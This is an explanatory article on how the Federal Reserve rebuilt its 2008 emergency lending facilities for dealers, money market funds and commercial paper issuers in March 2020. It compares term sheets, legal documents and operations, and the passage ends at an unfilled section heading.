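# How the Federal Reserve Reused Its 2008 Emergency Facilities in March 2020, and What the AI Equivalent Would Be

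## What did the Federal Reserve build in 2008 and bring back in March 2020?

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, ordinarily lends to banks. In an emergency it can lend more widely through facilities, which are temporary programmes with published terms, each open to a defined class of borrowers. It opened several during the 2008 financial crisis, including three for the markets where companies, securities dealers and investment funds borrow and lend for days or weeks at a time. The Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF) lent to the securities firms that trade with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility (AMLF) lent to banks so they could buy assets from money market funds facing withdrawals. The Commercial Paper Funding Facility (CPFF) bought short-term company debt. All three had closed by early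 2010. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through the country, the Federal Reserve announced new versions of all three within two days. The PDCF and CPFF kept their names, and the AMLF became the Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility (MMLF).

### The markets behind the facilities

Commercial paper is short-term, usually unsecured debt that companies and banks sell to fund daily operations. A manufacturer might sell some to meet payroll while it waits for customers to pay. Because most of it is unsecured, normally only highly rated borrowers can sell it. The exception is asset-backed commercial paper, which a separate company issues against a pool of loans or other assets. Boyarchenko, Crump and colleagues (2022), most of them economists at the New York Fed, put the whole market at $2.1 trillion at its peak in mid-2007 and about $1.1 trillion in early 2020, after the asset-backed part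 had shrunk sharply.

Issuers typically repay maturing commercial paper by selling new paper, which is called rolling over. Most new issues run for a single day, so some borrowers sell new paper every morning. A company with good prospects for the year can run out of cash within a week if investors stop buying its paper.

Money market funds have historically been the largest of those buyers. They take in cash from households, companies and public bodies, invest it in safe short-term debt, and let investors withdraw at short notice. Government funds hold almost only government and agency securities and loans backed by them. Prime funds also buy private debt, including commercial paper, and pay investors a little more as a result. At the end of 2019, US money funds held $4.3 trillion, of which prime funds had 28 per cent, according to Anadu, Cipriani and colleagues (2022). Prime funds are prone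 to runs because investors can withdraw cash today, while the paper the funds hold matures weeks later. A fund meets the first withdrawals with its cash and by selling whatever is easiest to sell, so the investors who stay are left with the assets that are harder to sell.

Primary dealers are the securities firms that act as the New York Fed's trading counterparties. They also make markets, buying securities from clients who want to sell and holding them until another client wants to buy. They finance this inventory with repurchase agreements, or repo. The dealer sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price, which is in effect a loan with the securities as collateral. In tri-party repo, a clearing bank holds and values the collateral and moves the cash between the two sides. Like an issuer of commercial paper, a dealer that borrows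 overnight has to find lenders again every day.

A bank in the same position can borrow from its regional Reserve Bank at the discount window, against collateral, at a posted rate called the primary credit rate. Most primary dealers are not banks, and they have no direct access to the window even when they belong to a group that owns a bank (Martin and McLaughlin 2022, *The Primary Dealer Credit Facility*). Money funds and manufacturers have no direct access either.

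Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, allows the Federal Reserve to lend to borrowers other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Federal Reserve used this authority to create all the facilities described here. According to Econ Focus (2020), the Richmond Fed's magazine, it made no loans under Section 13(3) between the 1930s and 2008.

Trouble in one of these markets soon spreads to the others. Suppose investors start to leave prime funds. The funds stop buying paper that matures in more than a few days and try to sell some of what they hold. Issuers can now borrow only overnight, so more of their debt falls due each morning. Sellers turn to dealers, who must finance whatever they buy. If repo lenders want higher rates or shorter terms, the dealers buy less and prices fall further. Falling prices give more investors a reason to leave. Companies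 that cannot sell paper draw on the credit lines their banks had promised them, so the banks need more cash too.

### 2008: dealers, then funds, then issuers

The crisis of 2008 hit these markets one after another over about seven months. In March, repo lenders worried about dealers with large exposures to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Bear Stearns, an investment bank, nearly went bankrupt. On Sunday 16 March, the Federal Reserve (2008) announced the PDCF, which would open the next morning, and approved the financing arrangement between JPMorgan Chase and Bear Stearns. Dealers' borrowing from the PDCF rose to about $40 billion and fell back to zero by the middle of the year.

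Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Reserve Primary Fund, a money fund that held Lehman debt, "broke the buck", meaning that its shares fell below the $1 value investors took for granted. Investors then pulled money out of prime funds in general, whose assets fell 18 per cent in the month. Dealers also returned to the PDCF, and their borrowing passed $140 billion after the Federal Reserve widened the range of collateral it would accept.

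On Friday 19 September, the Federal Reserve (2008) announced the AMLF, which financed banks' purchases of asset-backed commercial paper from money market funds. The Treasury offered a guarantee to investors in those funds on the same day (New Bagehot Project, *Market Support Programs*), so it is hard to say how much each measure contributed to the later calm.

The AMLF helped funds sell one kind of commercial paper but did little for companies that needed to issue new paper. On 7 October, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors reported in *Board announces creation of the Commercial Paper Funding Facility (CPFF)* (2008) that funds and other investors were avoiding longer maturities, the stock of outstanding paper had shrunk, and issuers had to refinance a growing share of it every day. The CPFF bought three-month paper directly from issuers through a special purpose vehicle, a separate company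 that borrowed from the central bank to buy and hold the paper.

### March 2020: everything at once

In late January 2020, Federal Reserve officials saw the coronavirus as one risk among several. It came up 17 times at that month's policy meeting, according to Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026), mostly as a danger to markets and to growth abroad. As late as 2 March, the official who manages the Federal Reserve's market operations reported that money markets had been resilient. The next day, the Federal Open Market Committee cut its target interest rate by half a percentage point.

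The run on prime funds began on 6 March. By the 26th, domestic prime funds had lost $143 billion, or 19 per cent of their assets at the end of 2019. Funds for institutional investors lost a third of their assets, while retail funds lost a tenth. Much of the money moved to government funds, which took in $827 billion over the month. This was far more than prime funds lost, because investors of every sort were selling what they could and building up cash. Even US Treasury securities became hard to trade, and some dealers told the Federal Reserve that the market in older Treasury issues had ceased to function effectively.

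The run spread to commercial paper largely as the general account would predict. Research published by VoxEU found that prime funds hoarded cash and avoided anything longer than a week. The market manager told the Committee that by the end of the second week of March, issuance beyond one week had reportedly "almost dried up". That was hearsay from traders, and Boyarchenko and colleagues found no drop in issuance in the data, though the amount outstanding began to fall that month. Prices are better evidence. Three-month paper from nonfinancial companies paid an average of 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) over a benchmark rate in 2019. By 17 March the gap was ten times as wide, and before the end of the month it passed 300 basis points.

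The Federal Reserve first used its ordinary tools on a very large scale. On 12 March it offered dealers $500 billion of three-month repo and $500 billion of one-month repo, to be repeated weekly, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview, *Federal Reserve*. Dealers borrowed far less. On Sunday 15 March the Federal Open Market Committee cut its target rate by one percentage point, to between zero and 0.25 per cent, and agreed to buy at least $700 billion of Treasury and mortgage securities. The Board also lowered the rate on discount window loans and extended their terms.

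None of this went directly to companies that couldn't find buyers for their commercial paper, or to funds whose investors were withdrawing their money. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020), participants in the Sunday meeting thought Section 13(3) measures might be needed and that it would be prudent to develop them and be ready to use them.

The Federal Reserve announced the CPFF at 10:45 on Tuesday morning (Federal Reserve, 2020) and the PDCF at six that evening (Federal Reserve, 2020). It announced the MMLF at 11:30 on Wednesday night, late enough that the Congressional Research Service dates it to Thursday. The Federal Reserve (2020) described the MMLF's structure as "very similar" to that of the 2008 AMLF. WilmerHale's client alert *Federal Reserve Announces Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility* (2020) also presented the MMLF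 as another tool from the financial crisis.

The Fed made the three announcements within a span of less than 37 hours. The table pairs each new facility with the 2008 facility it was modeled on, following the New York Fed's *Federal Reserve 13(3) Facilities Announced during COVID-19 Pandemic*.

| Who needed cash | 2008 facility and announcement | 2020 facility and announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Securities dealers | PDCF, 16 March | PDCF, 17 March |
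| Money market funds | AMLF, 19 September | MMLF, 18 March |
| Issuers of commercial paper | CPFF, 7 October | CPFF, 17 March |

The Federal Reserve announced more facilities on 23 March and 9 April. One also revived a 2008 facility, but those for corporate bonds, cities and states, and small and medium-sized businesses had no 2008 counterpart.

By late April the strains in short-term funding had eased. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for that month's meeting list the three facilities among the likely reasons, along with the repo operations, the discount window and dollar loans to foreign central banks. Because so many measures were operating at once, nobody has been able to separate their effects cleanly, and Martin and McLaughlin acknowledge this difficulty for the PDCF.

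### Mortgage losses and a virus

The 2008 crisis began inside the financial system, with losses on mortgages. Lenders pulled back from dealers and banks because they could not tell which were solvent. In the commercial paper market, asset-backed paper caused the most worry, and financial firms had issued or sponsored a large share of all commercial paper. In 2020 the shock came from outside the financial system, as the pandemic and the measures against it cut off the income of airlines, hotels and shops. The main concern in commercial paper was whether ordinary companies could keep borrowing. Several participants in the 15 March meeting thought the comparison with 2008 was misleading because the new shock had started outside finance and was temporary, and because the banks were healthy.

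But the two runs looked much alike. Prime funds lost 18 per cent of their assets in one and 19 per cent in the other. In both, institutions led the withdrawals and the money went to government funds. Rates for the safest borrowers rose less in 2020, but the overnight spread for second-tier companies reached 3.2 percentage points, close to the 3.8 points reached in September 2008.

Rules written after 2008 to make the funds sturdier probably worsened a run in 2020 that would have happened anyway. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the funds, let a prime fund charge investors a fee for leaving, or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, if the share of its assets that it could turn into cash within a week fell below 30 per cent. That gave investors a reason to get out before the fund reached the threshold. Anadu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that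 institutional funds whose share was ten percentage points lower at the end of 2019 had daily outflows 1.1 percentage points higher during the run. The rule can hardly be the whole explanation, since withdrawals from retail funds showed no such pattern and investors also fled short-term bond funds that had no such fees or limits on withdrawals.

The three facilities address the inability to roll over short-term debt. That problem looks much the same whether the panic starts with mortgages or a virus, which is why the 2008 designs were worth reusing. Kim Schoenholtz, an economist at New York University, told Econ Focus that the Federal Reserve had needed years to develop its crisis tools the first time and had now revived them "almost instantaneously".

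That is true of the announcements but less true of the lending, because none of the three facilities opened sooner after its announcement than its 2008 model had. In 2020 the Federal Reserve had the old documents and some of the people who had written them. What did it gain from having done this before?

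## What does it take to open an emergency facility, and what was already on file?

Daleep Singh became head of the New York Fed's Markets Group in February 2020. In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2022), he described how his colleagues set up each facility. They worked out what had gone wrong in a market, drafted a one- or two-page term sheet with the Board of Governors, and agreed every word of it with the Treasury. Then they identified the skills the facility needed, found staff and outside firms to supply them, and built the controls and reporting lines. A facility also needs formal votes, legal agreements, collateral valuation and user registration, which Singh said little about.

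Singh's account is reliable on the order of the work but less reliable on what the Fed had kept from 2008, because he spent that crisis on a trading floor. It also covers every facility the New York Fed ran in 2020, several of which were new.

The best public inventory of the papers already on file is the New York Fed's *Doomsday Book* (2006), a collection of draft agreements and legal memoranda that the bank's lawyers have kept for emergencies since the early 1990s. They added the documents of the 2008 crisis in a new edition in 2012.

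### Diagnosis, terms and votes

In late February 2020, about three weeks before the announcements, Singh asked his teams how they would restart the PDCF, the CPFF and other facilities from 2008. He also called the deputy Treasury secretary, Justin Muzinich, to ask whether he was familiar with the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (TALF), which had lent to investors in securities backed by loans. Singh thought TALF was the most relevant of the old facilities because this shock threatened businesses outside finance. The New York Fed decided against reviving the Term Auction Facility, which had auctioned loans to banks, because banks were already borrowing enough at the discount window. Officials chose among the old facilities based on current market prices and what bankers, fund managers and other contacts were telling them.

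The term sheet sets who may use a facility, against what collateral, at what price and until when. Reuse is easy to check here because the Fed had published the 2008 terms. Boyarchenko and colleagues compared the 2008 and 2020 versions of the CPFF and found the same limits on how much each issuer could sell, the same registration rules and, at first, the same total price for top-rated unsecured paper.

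A fixed term sheet also removed a problem from 2008, when Reserve Banks could restrict or refuse access for borrowers they thought risky. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, asked in *Federal Reserve System* (2011) for clearer guidance on how staff should use that discretion. Fed officials later told GAO that staff had no such discretion in 2020. Anyone who met the conditions in the term sheet could take part, and nobody could waive those conditions. GAO accepted this explanation.

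The 2008 papers were less help in dealing with the Treasury. The 2020 CPFF began with a formal arrangement for the Treasury to absorb losses, which the original had lacked. Singh's side wanted a single special purpose vehicle to hold all the Treasury's money, so that the Fed could direct it to whichever market needed it most. The Treasury refused because it wanted Congress to see how much money backed each facility. Singh thought the partnership made the response stronger, but conceded that coordination may have slowed and complicated the work.

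The Board then has to vote. Section 13(3) normally requires at least five governors to approve, though since 2001 a unanimous vote has been enough when fewer than five are available. The New York Fed had draft resolutions for the Board and for its own directors, both dating back to 1988. It also had a model request for authority from the Kansas City Fed, which the binder's editor told colleagues to use only as a drafting aid. The editor still described all three drafts in the 2012 edition, but they are missing from its table of contents, perhaps by accident.

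### Agreements, opinions and collateral

After the vote, lawyers still have to write the agreements that set out who owes what and what the lender may do if the borrower fails to pay. In September 2008 the New York Fed rescued the insurer AIG without complete documents. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, later called this "low doc lending" in court. He testified that the papers gave the government no power over how AIG was run, even though the New York Fed wanted to replace some of the company's directors (Carrier Management, 2014).

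By 2012 the New York Fed's lawyers had a folder for almost every facility the bank had run in the crisis. The CPFF folder held agreements that outside lawyers had apparently drafted. The PDCF folder held the New York Fed's own papers and those of the clearing banks, whose standard documents governed the relationship between borrower and lender. The lawyers had no folder for the AMLF, whose documents the Boston Fed had prepared, and they referred readers to a paper on the Boston Fed's website. The missing folder probably mattered little, since the Boston Fed also ran the MMLF in 2020.

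A filed agreement still needs work before anyone can reuse it. The lawyers had "sanitized" many of the pre-2008 agreements, turning documents from particular deals into general forms. They seem to have filed most of the 2008 agreements unchanged, on discs because there were so many pages, but they corrected at least one. The signed loan agreement with JPMorgan Chase for the rescue of Bear Stearns confused the borrower with the lender in one paragraph, so they filed a corrected copy for later users.

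Boyarchenko and colleagues write that the 2020 CPFF drew on the "legal, trading, investment, custodial, administrative, and risk management blueprints" of the 2008 one. Their account is good evidence because one of them was a director in the Markets Group. But they do not identify the documents, and they are writing only about the CPFF.

The evidence of reuse is weakest for legal opinions, in which lawyers explain why the law permits a particular kind of loan. The index to the 2012 edition lists a Board staff opinion on the PDCF dated 2 April 2008, more than two weeks after the facility opened. It has no separate entry for an opinion on the CPFF or the AMLF, though the Board may have had its own legal opinions on them. The New York Fed's editor still found the PDCF opinion interesting but considered most older opinions on emergency lending obsolete, because the crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act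 of 2010 had changed the law so much. An opinion from New York also could not settle a question alone, because the Board's lawyers had long read the powers of Reserve Banks more narrowly than their New York colleagues did.

Neither Singh nor Boyarchenko and colleagues mention a specific 2008 opinion that lawyers reused. The lawyers very likely reread the old opinions, but this is an inference. According to Notes on the Crises' *The New York Federal Reserve’s “Doomsday Book” Has Been (Partially) Revealed*, the public version of the Doomsday Book is something like an annotated bibliography and leaves out the memoranda, so outsiders cannot check the inference by comparing the texts.

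A lender has to value collateral, and it usually takes off a margin, or haircut, so a security worth $100 might support a loan of only $95. For the PDCF in 2008, the New York Fed accepted any collateral that the clearing banks handled and applied their existing haircuts. The CPFF bought mostly unsecured paper, so the equivalent task was to estimate how much might go unpaid. In 2011 GAO asked the Fed to document a plan for estimating losses across all its emergency lending if the economy got worse. The Fed's accounting manual already covered quarterly estimates of loan losses. But when GAO closed the recommendation, it relied largely on work from 2020, including the scenarios the Fed had used to decide how much money the Treasury should put in.

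### Outside firms, staff and controls

The Fed does not ordinarily buy commercial paper, so it hired firms that do. For the 2020 CPFF, the asset manager PIMCO handled the transactions and State Street, a bank, held the paper and kept the accounts. The Reserve Banks had also hired contractors in a hurry during the 2008 crisis. GAO found that they awarded 103 contracts worth $659.4 million for emergency work from 2008 to 2010, most of them without competition, including eight of the ten largest. Rescues of single firms relied on contractors more than market-wide facilities did.

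These awards complied with the New York Fed's rules, but the auditors wanted staff to seek as much competition as possible and to limit such contracts to the length of the emergency. The Reserve Banks adopted new model guidelines in June 2013. That August the New York Fed revised its own policy to include a time limit and recommend a clause letting the bank end a contract once the emergency had passed.

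Singh told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that staffing was "a massive challenge". Managers had to decide how many people to take from other jobs before they knew how much business a facility would do. They chose to train newcomers as well as call on people who had worked on the 2008 facilities.

The controls included limits on employees' own trading and on who could see sensitive information, as well as data systems and reports to the New York Fed's directors, Congress and the inspector general. Singh described these as processes "we had to create", even though the Fed had run similar facilities before and auditors had found no significant problems with their accounts. He may have been thinking mainly of the new facilities, but the Fed had also improvised some of its controls in 2008. The New York Fed's code of conduct did not specifically bar employees from investing in certain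 nonbank firms that received emergency help, so the bank relied on a federal criminal law about conflicts of interest. The Fed revised its rules on share ownership in July 2011, the month of the audit. In December 2015 the Board also finished a rule on how it would justify each use of Section 13(3) to Congress. So by 2020 some of the requirements were already written, but staff still had to build the reporting for each facility.

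### Registering users and opening

The PDCF needed little registration because its users were already trading with the New York Fed. The editor of the 2006 binder pointed out that a primary dealer would not have to sign a new repo agreement. That helps explain how the facility could open the morning after its announcement in 2008. The CPFF served companies that had no such relationship. They had to register, pay a fee of ten basis points and sell their paper through a dealer. The 2020 version made its first purchases on 14 April, four weeks after its announcement.

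Payments can also delay a facility's opening. The New York Fed had a template for giving a nonbank borrower its own account, but without an electronic connection its staff could probably process only 20 to 30 outgoing payments a day. The two facilities avoided this limit by using their markets' existing systems. The PDCF ran through the clearing banks, and the CPFF used the dealers, trading platform and clearing house that handle commercial paper.

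The table sorts the main 2008 material by the evidence that staff used it again in 2020.

| Material from 2008 | Where it was | Evidence of reuse in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Published terms of the CPFF | Public | Documented; Boyarchenko and colleagues list terms that stayed the same |
| CPFF agreements and operating arrangements | New York Fed | Documented in general, without a list of papers |
| PDCF agreements | New York Fed and clearing banks | Singh asked staff to restart the facility; reuse of the papers is inferred |
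| AMLF agreements | Boston Fed | Inferred from the similar design and from Boston's role in both |
| Board staff opinion on the PDCF | New York Fed | None; reuse is a guess |

### What the staff of 2008 had inherited

The staff of 2008 also had older documents on file. The 2006 edition of the Doomsday Book, the last released edition from before the crisis, contains an agreement for emergency loans under Section 13(3), in a long and a short form. Lawyers first drafted it in 1988 and rewrote it in 1996, 1999 and 2001. The New York Fed's collection also had guarantees, a power of attorney, and memoranda on subjects such as lending to securities dealers and to local governments. The collection was meant to save time, but its editor warned that it was not an "off-the-shelf" solution, because every crisis is different and the agreements would probably need changes.

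It seems to have done so in March 2008. When Bear Stearns was running out of cash, the New York Fed lent money to JPMorgan Chase, which passed it on to Bear Stearns. The loan was non-recourse, meaning that if JPMorgan did not repay, the Fed could claim only the collateral. But JPMorgan would ordinarily have had to default to hand over the collateral, and a default on one loan can put a bank in default on others. The lawyers therefore gave JPMorgan a put option, which let it surrender the collateral and cancel the debt without defaulting.

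The Doomsday Book once contained a template for this kind of two-stage loan. The editor removed it in 2004, partly because it no longer seemed necessary and partly because it had this same flaw, and noted that a put option might fix the problem. That description of the flaw and its likely solution was still on file in 2008. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed at the time, later said the idea for the loan came from the binder.

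The collection was less suited to facilities for whole markets, such as the PDCF and CPFF, which needed different documents. Its main lending agreement covered one borrower at a time and gave the Fed strong legal protection against a firm it might never have dealt with. By 2012 the editor had concluded that a sound bank short of cash was a poor model for an emergency, and that the real problems were insolvent banks and markets where assets would not sell.

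The 2006 edition included an unfinished draft agreement for non-recourse loans in a market where everyone was rushing to sell. The AMLF later lent on the same principle, though there is no sign that the Boston Fed's lawyers used the New York draft. In 2012 the editor expected to leave the draft unfinished, since the New York Fed by then preferred to buy or finance assets through a special purpose vehicle, as it had for the CPFF.

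### The record between the crises

The New York Fed kept the Doomsday Book confidential, and the public first learned of it from Geithner's memoir. When AIG investors sued over the terms of the rescue, government lawyers asked the judge to keep the book's contents under seal, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Fed Is Silent on Doomsday Book a Blueprint for Fighting Crises*. In June 2022 the New York Fed released 122 pages from the 2006 and 2012 editions to a finance professor and withheld other documents. The book's contents as of March 2020 are therefore not public.

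Every lawyer at the New York Fed received the 2012 edition. The bank had stopped distributing it outside the legal department because it seemed to confuse other staff more than it helped them. Staff who would have to trade, settle and account for a new facility needed different records.

GAO's 2011 audit led the Fed to write more down. GAO made seven recommendations, and the Board agreed that they would help in a future crisis and promised to "strongly consider" how to respond. The Fed met four of them through changes it made between 2011 and 2015. GAO closed two more because of what the Fed did in 2020, so those gaps may well have been open when the pandemic began. The last recommendation, that the Board document which decisions and risks in an emergency programme the Reserve Banks must bring to it, was still open when GAO asked about it in June 2021. In March 2020 officials in New York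 and Washington were settling such matters in daily conversation.

Some of the record was public. Brookings (2018) released a draft chapter on the legal powers available in 2008, the lending vehicles officials had built with them, and the powers Congress had since taken away. Adrian, Kimbrough and Marchioni published a study of the CPFF in the New York Fed's journal in May 2011. They described the commercial paper market, the economics of the facility and how it operated. They attributed its effectiveness to careful pricing, low credit risk, a quick start, and a design that was simple to use, followed market conventions and was open to much of the market.

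Boyarchenko and colleagues refer readers to that study for the details of the original facility, and they thank Marchioni for contributing to their article. They do not say whether anyone consulted the study in March 2020, but it was available to anyone rebuilding the CPFF, along with the legal folder and the published terms.

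## How was the commercial paper facility rebuilt?

Of the three facilities, the CPFF is the easiest to compare with its 2008 version, because the Fed published the term sheets and operating rules for both. The Fed reused most of the 2008 text, then changed several terms, some within a week and others after nearly all the lending was over.

### One sale from registration to repayment

Suppose a manufacturer has had as much as $400 million of commercial paper outstanding in the past year. In April 2020, $100 million of its paper is about to mature, and investors will buy only new paper that matures within a few days. The company wants to borrow for three months.

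The company has to register at least two business days before it sells. Under the rules in the New York Fed's *FAQs* (2020), it certifies that it is solvent and cannot get adequate credit from banks. Credit available only at abnormal prices can count as inadequate, so this requirement is less strict than it sounds. The company also certifies the most it may sell and pays a fee of ten basis points on that maximum. This company wants to sell only $100 million, but its maximum is $400 million, so it pays $400,000.

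The New York Fed posts its rate by 8:00 a.m. on the day of the sale, set at the three-month overnight index swap rate plus a fixed margin. The swap rate is roughly the average overnight interest rate that traders expect over the next three months, so it includes very little compensation for the risk of default. The company tells its dealer how much it wants to sell, and the dealer has until 10:30 to notify PIMCO, the New York Fed's investment manager. The dealer and PIMCO trade on an electronic platform that the market already uses for new paper.

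The special purpose vehicle, CP Funding Facility II LLC, buys the paper for less than its face value, and the difference is the interest. If the swap rate is 0.10 per cent and the margin is 110 basis points, the issuing company pays 1.20 per cent a year. That is 0.30 per cent for 90 days, because the market counts a year as 360 days. The company receives $99.7 million and owes $100 million.

The New York Fed lends the vehicle the cash at the rate it pays banks on excess reserves and takes all the vehicle's assets as security. The trade settles the same day through the Depository Trust Company, the usual clearing house for commercial paper. State Street holds the paper as custodian.

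Three months later the company pays the vehicle $100 million, and the vehicle repays the New York Fed with interest. The vehicle keeps the fee and the rest of its earnings as a cushion. If the company failed to pay, that cushion and $10 billion of Treasury money would absorb the loss before it reached the New York Fed.

A company that still can't find investors after three months may sell to the vehicle again, up to a limit on its total outstanding paper, whoever holds it. In the New York Fed's example, an issuer with a $1 billion limit has sold $500 million of paper to private investors and sells another $500 million to the vehicle. Private investors then buy another $300 million. When the vehicle's paper matures, the vehicle can buy only $200 million of new paper, because investors already hold $800 million. The Fed's share therefore shrinks as private lending returns, and a company can't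 use the facility to borrow more than it did before the crisis.

Companies could also use the money to buy back their own paper from investors early. *The Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, pointed out that this would ease the strain on money market funds that held the paper.

### The two sets of terms

The Federal Reserve's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility 2020* (2020), the term sheet issued with the announcement on 17 March, repeats whole sentences from the New York Fed's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2009), a late version of the original terms. The 2020 facility also kept the daily 8:00 and 10:30 deadlines and the two business days for registration that appear in the New York Fed's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2008), a page of questions and answers for the first version.

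| Term | 2008 facility | 2020 facility |
|---|---|---|
| Special purpose vehicle | CPFF LLC | CP Funding Facility II LLC |
| Maturity of the paper | Three months | Three months |
| Registration fee | 10 basis points of the issuer's limit | Same |
| Issuer's limit | Highest amount outstanding between 1 January and 31 August 2008 | Highest amount outstanding between 16 March 2019 and 16 March 2020 |
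| Price of unsecured paper, over the swap rate | 200 basis points, half of it a surcharge | 200 basis points, then 110 |
| Price of asset-backed paper, over the swap rate | 300 basis points | Same as unsecured paper |
| Minimum rating | Top tier | Top tier, with one sale allowed after a downgrade |
| Rating agencies | Fitch, Moody's and S&P | Same, plus DBRS, Kroll and A.M. Best from 26 May |
| Municipal paper | No | Yes, from 23 March |
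| Treasury support | Special deposit at the New York Fed | $10 billion of equity in the vehicle |
| Dealers | Primary dealers | Primary dealers, plus seven others from September |
| Names of users | Confidential at the time | Public a year after the facility ends |
| Peak holdings | Nearly $350 billion | $4.3 billion |

The 2020 price matched the 2008 price only for issuers without collateral or a guarantee. Under the original terms, which the Federal Reserve (2008) published on 14 October 2008, an unsecured issuer paid a lending rate of 100 basis points over the swap rate, plus a credit surcharge of another 100. An issuer could avoid the surcharge by providing collateral or a guarantee that the New York Fed accepted. The 2020 term sheet set a single price of 200 basis points and had no such option.

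The single price was a cut of 100 basis points for asset-backed paper from the start. By the end of March 2020, this paper made up only about 24 per cent of the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*. Boyarchenko and colleagues say the Fed stopped distinguishing between types of issuer because asset-backed paper had declined and the trouble had shifted to nonfinancial companies.

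The sheet of 17 March 2020 omits a rule that was in the June 2009 terms, which suggests that the drafters did not start from the latest template. The Fed had added the rule in January 2009 to bar asset-backed programmes that had stopped selling to outside investors before the CPFF existed, because it did not want to revive programmes that the market had abandoned. The Federal Reserve's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2020), the sheet that took effect in July, restores the rule with new dates. The drafters may have worked from the October 2008 text, which was older than the rule, in which case the Fed briefly lost a correction it had already made. Or they may have left the rule out to keep the first sheet short, since the Fed had said that more detailed terms would follow.

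The 2020 terms also left the Fed some discretion over who could take part, although its officials later told GAO that staff had none. The Federal Reserve made ratings "subject to review", a phrase that is not in the June 2009 terms, and the New York Fed reserved the right to limit or refuse any issuer's participation. Staff may never have used these powers.

### Why the Fed copied so closely

Michael Held was the New York Fed's corporate secretary in 2008 and its general counsel in 2020. He explained in an interview with the Yale Program on Financial Stability why the Fed stayed so close to the old designs. "Any deviation from how we did it before creates a new layer of complexity," he said, because people would ask why the Fed had changed it. He thought such confusion could weaken the announcement effect, in which a promise of help calms a market before any money is lent.

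Held had been asked why the Treasury's $10 billion did not cap the size of the CPFF. The facilities that drew on the CARES Act, the stimulus law that Congress passed later in March, could each lend only a set multiple of the Treasury's contribution. The CPFF had no such ratio, and its only ceiling was the sum of all the issuers' limits, in a market of about $1.1 trillion. Held thought a ratio might have led people to think the support would run out. He thought some of the revived facilities did not strictly need a special purpose vehicle, but gave a similar reason for using one again.

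This is a sensible reason to copy a first announcement. Traders who remembered 2008 could recognise the CPFF from its name and a short description, and knew the first one had worked. But nobody can test the claim on the CPFF, because the Fed changed some of its most visible terms six days later, the same day it announced several larger programmes.

Boyarchenko and colleagues report that market participants resisted the registration fee more in 2020 than in 2008, even though the Fed had kept the same fee structure. The example of the manufacturer helps explain why. If the company sells $100 million once, its $400,000 fee adds the equivalent of 160 basis points a year, which is more than the facility's margin. If it sells the same amount four times, the fee adds only 40 basis points. The fee was therefore hard to justify for a company that expected to need help only once.

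### What the Fed changed afterwards

On 23 March 2020 the Fed cut the facility's price from 200 basis points over the swap rate to 110. A lender of last resort wants its price to be above normal market rates, so that borrowers leave when conditions improve, but below the rates they face in a panic. By 17 March top-rated nonfinancial companies were paying roughly 180 basis points over the swap rate for three-month money, so at 200 the facility was no cheaper for a typical company that could still find a buyer. Boyarchenko and colleagues write that the Fed lowered the price to bring it closer to those of its other facilities and to take account of market conditions.

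At the old price, the manufacturer would have paid an annual rate of 2.10 per cent instead of 1.20 per cent, or $525,000 in interest on $100 million of 90-day paper instead of $300,000. The cut saves the company $225,000 ($100 million × 0.90 per cent × 90/360).

On the same day, the Fed opened the facility to municipal issuers, which the 2008 version had excluded, as the law firm Davis Polk noted in *Fed Expands Commercial Paper Funding Facility to Cover Municipal Issuers* (2020). The pandemic had raised costs for cities and states and made their tax revenues uncertain. The Fed also expanded the MMLF that day to cover more kinds of municipal debt.

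The revised terms also changed the rules for companies that lost their top rating. During the life of the first CPFF, rating agencies had downgraded several insurers, which risked losing access just as borrowing became harder. The Fed's original 2020 terms covered downgrades in a footnote but left the price open. A company with a top-tier rating on 17 March could make one more sale after a downgrade, as long as it had not fallen below the second tier. According to the law firm Chapman, the limit was originally the amount the company had outstanding on 17 March. The Fed changed this to the amount outstanding the day before the downgrade and set the price at 200 basis points over the swap rate.

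So if an airline lost its top rating in May with $150 million of paper outstanding, it could sell up to that amount to the vehicle and would have three months to find other funding. A company that was already in the second tier on 17 March could not sell any paper to the vehicle.

The revised term sheet also changed the Treasury's role. The first version had described the Treasury's $10 billion only as "credit protection" for the New York Fed. Now the Treasury would invest the money directly in the vehicle as equity, partly because the law requires the Fed to be satisfied with the security for its loans. The Fed based the amount on the highest historical rate at which top-rated issuers had lost their prime rating within a year. This was a cautious test, since no top-rated commercial paper has ever defaulted, according to Boyarchenko and colleagues. The Federal Reserve (2020) told Congress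 that it expected no losses, and that all five Board members and the Treasury secretary had approved the expansions.

The Fed made two more changes that had less to do with the March panic. On 26 May it began to accept ratings from DBRS, Kroll and, for insurers only, A.M. Best, provided the issuer also had a qualifying rating from Fitch, Moody's or S&P. An issuer with several ratings needed two in the top tier, so a company with a top-tier rating from Moody's but a second-tier one from S&P had not qualified. After the change, a top-tier rating from Kroll could count as its second.

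In July the Fed opened the facility to dealers other than primary dealers, both to add capacity and to let more kinds of firms take part in its programmes. Seven joined between September 2020 and February 2021, after checks on their finances, trading systems and compliance.

Apart from the revived rule on inactive asset-backed programmes, these changes made the facility cheaper, safer for the Fed or open to more firms. That may be why the Fed could depart from the 2008 terms so soon without doing the damage Held feared. Investors would have had more reason to worry if the Fed had announced generous terms and then tightened them.

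### Why companies sold so little

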